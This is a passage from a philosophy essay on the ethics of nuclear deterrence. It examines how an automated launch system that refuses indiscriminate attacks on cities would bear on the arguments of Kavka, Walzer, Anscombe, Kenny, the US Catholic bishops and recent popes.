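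Ramsey would have had most reason to welcome the discriminate force, because it threatens only what its owner could rightly do. But a force that reliably refused indiscriminate attacks would weaken one of his layers of deterrence, the enemy's fear that a state might exceed its limits in the confusion of war. If *r* reached 1 in the example, only the 20 units from discriminate retaliation would remain, including any fear the attacker had for civilians near the targets. A state that followed Ramsey would then have to find other legitimate ways to hurt an invader, such as better conventional forces, or accept that some invaders would not be deterred.

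### A bluff that ten people could keep

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez argued that a nuclear bluff is impossible because thousands of people must be willing to carry out the threat. A machine could make this premise false in two ways. If it blocks attacks on cities without the crews' knowledge, only a few leaders and engineers have to keep the secret. If it also does much of the crews' work, fewer people have to be willing to fire. Grimal and Pollard note that two people verify an American launch order at every stage, and think an artificial intelligence could conceivably replace one of them each time.

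Suppose a state takes this to the limit, so that only the ten people who run its force know it will never fire on a city, while the enemy and the state's own citizens believe it would. Such a bluff might last for years, but it would be less stable than it looks because each new president would have to be told or kept in the dark. Telling him means more people know the secret, and he might have the block on attacking cities removed. If he isn't told, he may sincerely intend the massacre that the block is there to prevent.

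The three philosophers would probably still condemn it. They thought the intention behind deterrence lies in what a nation publicly proposes to do, whatever its president privately thinks. The state in the example still proposes to destroy cities, and the officials and voters who support it are supporting that proposal. Automation would spare the crews from intending a massacre, but a citizen who votes for a party because it promises to destroy Moscow if the Russians attack would still intend one.

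Kavka's account of collective intention supports the opposite conclusion. He imagines a country with enough shelters for everyone, whose citizens would all do their best to get one another inside. If nobody has made workable plans and an attack would obviously bring chaos, he says, the country does not genuinely intend to protect its people, however willing they are. By similar reasoning, a country whose missiles cannot be fired at Moscow does not intend to destroy it, even if every citizen is in favour. The parallel is imperfect, because the citizens in Kavka's example can see their plan would fail, while the citizens behind the secret city force think theirs would work.

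Both judgements may be right. The nation would not intend a massacre, because it is not organised to carry one out, but many of its members would intend to take part in one. This is the reverse of Kavka's society, in which every individual secretly means to refuse but the nation would probably retaliate anyway. Someone who holds the wrongful intentions principle would still condemn those members' intentions, even if the nation itself had no such intention.

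### What would be lost if deterrence failed

Kavka and Walzer both defend some threats that it would be wrong to carry out, so neither has much reason to regret a refusal to carry them out once deterrence has failed. Kavka grants that full retaliation might punish the leaders who began the war and stop them from dominating the world afterwards. But he argues that it would also kill many millions of innocent people, set back recovery everywhere and perhaps put enough fallout and dust into the atmosphere to end the human race. He thinks that once a nuclear war had started, the right policy would probably be to carry out only scrupulous attacks on military and economic targets far from cities, if any, which is roughly what a force that refuses indiscriminate attacks would do.

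The possible loss comes earlier, when an enemy that knows about the refusal attacks because of it. So the secret city force looks ideal from Kavka's point of view. It frightens the enemy as much as a real threat would, and nobody has to become a worse person to mean the threat, except any crews who do not know the truth.

It would also undermine Kavka's case for the real threat. He allows a state to intend a massacre only if it probably has to, which he says is true only where an enemy would be likely to see through a bluff. He expected bluffing to be promising in all but a few real cases. Nuclear deterrence seemed a possible exception because so many people take part in it. If a machine made the bluff safe, the state would no longer need to intend a massacre, and a government that kept the real threat could not appeal to Kavka's exception.

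Walzer's argument from supreme emergency leads to a similar result. He excuses an immoral threat because governments may have no other protection against destruction or blackmail. If the discriminate force would deter the enemy, governments have another protection, and the excuse for threatening cities no longer applies. If it would not, because the enemy is too sure that the force would refuse to attack cities, Walzer would presumably let governments go on threatening cities while they looked for something better. His judgement, unlike Anscombe's, therefore depends on where the threshold lies.

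Even after deterrence has failed, refusal could lead to more deaths if the victim still has cities to protect. Suppose an enemy destroys one of a country's ten cities. Walzer's point that retaliation would save nobody applies to a country already in ruins, but this country still needs to deter further attacks. If it has the secret city force and does not fire, the enemy will raise his estimate of *r* towards 1, and his expected loss from attacking a second city will fall towards zero. The refusal may stay secret through decades of peace, but it is unlikely to stay secret after the first occasion on which everyone expected the state to fire. The discriminate force would do better here, because it could respond by striking the enemy's remaining army or missiles.

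### Who is responsible for the fear

Even an honest state will leave its enemy with some doubt. If *r* is 0.6, the discriminate force gives the attacker an expected loss of 60. He would invade without the 40 units of that loss that come from his fear of an attack the state has renounced.

Anscombe describes a man who goes to prison for refusing to do something, knowing that he will lose his job as a result. She says that no reasonable person would call the loss of his job intentional. In the same way, an honest state that has given up attacks on cities, made its executors refuse them and done what it safely can to prove this has not chosen the enemy's remaining fear. Some of that fear comes from the enemy's own suspicions, and some may come from what the state did in earlier wars.

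But a state can also deliberately leave others in doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz list ways a government could convince others that it had automated its launches, such as demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly so that leaders would face consequences for going back on their word, or telling other governments privately. It might instead stay vague on purpose. A government with a refusing force has the same choices. Suppose foreign inspectors could raise *r* from 0.6 to 0.9, which would cut the attacker's expected loss to 30, and the government turns them away because it has calculated this effect. It is then using the fear of a massacre to protect itself, even though its machine would prevent one.

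A government might also turn inspectors away because they could learn how to disable its missiles. That is a legitimate reason, and one can test whether it is the real one by proposing a safer proof, such as letting the enemy watch the government dismantle the large warheads that are useful only against cities. If the government refuses that as well, it probably wants the enemy to remain unsure whether it would attack cities.

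Gerald Dworkin proposed a similar test, which Kavka discusses. Dworkin compares two imaginary defences, each of which can turn back half the missiles an enemy fires. The first sends them to targets its owner has chosen in advance, in this case the enemy's cities. The second can only send them back to where they came from. Both might kill the same number of civilians, since the enemy may have put his missiles near cities, but Dworkin thinks that only the second is permissible. On Kavka's reading, the difference is that the second device's owner would accept a weaker deterrent if the enemy moved his bases away from cities, whereas the first device's owner would aim at the cities wherever the bases were. The discriminate force resembles the second device, as long as its owner would be content to see *r* rise.

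Kavka does not think the test settles the matter. He argues that a person may throw a stick of dynamite out of the window to save himself, even though it might hurt a passerby, and that a state may likewise shift a small risk onto foreigners to prevent a disaster. He cares more about how likely the harm is than about whether the state makes use of the fear. A refusing force does well by this standard too, because it can leave an enemy badly frightened while exposing his civilians to very little risk of deliberate attack.

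The override force does worse by either standard, because the enemy fears a decision that its owners might actually make. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny calls it bad faith to treat one's own possible crimes as a risk outside one's control. He describes a man who says he wants to end an affair but keeps going where he is likely to meet the woman, so that his friends begin to doubt him. Kavka draws a related distinction between deliberately risking a death, as someone does by driving a sick person to hospital too fast, and risking that one will deliberately kill, as a mild young man does by joining a violent gang. A government that renounces attacks on cities but keeps the power to override its force's refusal behaves more like the young man than the driver.

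The override also raises a practical problem. Kenny reported in the 1980s that American commanders, down to bomber pilots and submarine captains, appeared to have authority to release nuclear weapons if they lost contact with their headquarters in a war. If the power to override passed down with that authority, dozens of people could cancel the refusal just when they were most likely to want revenge. If it stayed at headquarters, an enemy who destroyed the headquarters would leave no one able to override the refusal.

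### Strikes that a refusal rule would allow

An executor that can refuse orders will refuse only those its rule covers. Suppose it must refuse any deliberate attack on civilians, and it is ordered to destroy an army headquarters, a rail junction and an air defence centre in a city of two million people, using a large warhead on each. All three are military targets, so the executor fires and most of the city's people die. Such a rule could have allowed attacks on all 60 targets that American planners had identified in Moscow.

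Grimal and Pollard come close to this problem when they apply their proposal to a nuclear launch. They accept that a nuclear strike on a military installation could pass their machine's check on the target. For the proportionality check, they suggest that the machine might have to accept proportionality as satisfied if commanders at the strategic level had authorised the launch and all the civilian deaths they expected from it. But the check is supposed to determine whether those deaths are acceptable, and relying on the commanders' judgment would confirm only that they gave the order.

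They also think that such checks work best high up the chain of command, where the information is available. The machine could even be part of the "football", the case an officer carries so that the American president can authorise a launch, and could stop a bad order before it was passed on. But somebody would still have to set the value of each target, and the president's staff might be tempted to value every target in Moscow very highly.

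The designers could add a limit on deaths, so that the machine refused any order likely to kill more than, say, 10,000 civilians in total. This would protect Moscow, but it would only approximate proportionality because it would ignore the military value of the target. The machine would allow an attack that killed 9,000 people to destroy an empty warehouse, and it would block one that killed 11,000 to destroy a missile about to kill a million. Weighing deaths against military value would be better, but people disagree about how to do that even when they have plenty of time. A low limit is probably the best rule a machine could apply reliably, and officers would still be responsible for refusing pointless attacks that fall below it.

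A rule against attacking civilians would meet only half of what the American bishops required in 1983, because they also ruled out disproportionate attacks. They forbade using nuclear weapons "for the purpose of destroying population centers or other predominantly civilian targets". A planner could claim that an attack on a predominantly civilian city was meant only to destroy a barracks there. The ban on disproportionate attacks would limit the deaths he could cause, whatever his purpose.

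Even a machine that judged proportionality perfectly would not remove the bishops' fear of escalation. A strike on a remote missile silo might kill few civilians and still begin an exchange that killed millions. Engineers could make the machine block any launch until its sensors had detected a nuclear explosion on the country's own territory, one of the signs the Soviet Perimeter system looked for. That would enforce the bishops' rule against first use, at least for a state with no allies to defend. But the bishops also asked whether anyone can reasonably hope to bring about justice and peace once both sides have fired, and blocking a first launch would not answer that.

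The discriminate force might also make disarmament harder. The bishops wanted the superpowers to begin their deep cuts with the systems that threaten the other side's retaliatory forces, which include accurate missiles aimed at remote silos. A state that builds more of these missiles because it has renounced attacks on cities may satisfy the principle of discrimination, but it would be adding the weapons the bishops most wanted to remove. The open city force threatens no silos, and its owner has little reason to keep it because he has admitted that he will never use it. It would fit the bishops' conditions well while he dismantled it.

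The secret city force fails the bishops' test if its crews believe in the threat, because they then intend attacks that the bishops say nobody may intend. It would also have broken the 1976 rule against threatening civilians, regardless of who knew that the force would refuse to attack. In 1983 the bishops asked for a "resolute willingness" to avoid both doing evil and intending it, even when our own survival is at stake. A machine cannot have that willingness, but leaders who install one and tell everyone about it may be showing it. If they hide the machine, they are asking their crews to be willing to do evil.

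### Why possession would still be condemned

A force that refused indiscriminate attacks would remove only part of the danger from accidents and mad leaders that Pope Francis cited against possessing nuclear weapons. It would refuse a mad leader's order to burn a city, but not an order for an unprovoked strike on remote silos, and it would not prevent a warhead from exploding by accident.

False alarms would remain dangerous too. *The Logic of Deterrence* describes how an operator's mistake at the American air defence headquarters in 1979 sent out a false warning of nuclear attack. Fighters took off from three bases. Some months later a faulty computer chip produced another false warning, and crews prepared about a hundred B-52 bombers for take-off. People found both errors in time. If they had not, a president might have ordered an attack on Soviet missile fields, and a machine that checked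 only for cities could have let the order through.

Francis's condemnation of possession covers all four forces. The open city force might escape it if its owner accepted the prohibition treaty's terms for admitting states that still have warheads. The other three could not qualify as they stand, because their owners want to keep them ready, or at least to make an enemy think they are ready.

Leo XIV's objection to a peace based on fear depends less on who would fire. It applies most clearly to the secret city force, which would never kill anyone in a city but works by frightening people with a lie. The discriminate force is more honest, but it still keeps the peace by making an enemy afraid. Even if paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas* leaves room for a machine that limits launches, Leo could approve of the limit and still want the state to give up the missiles.
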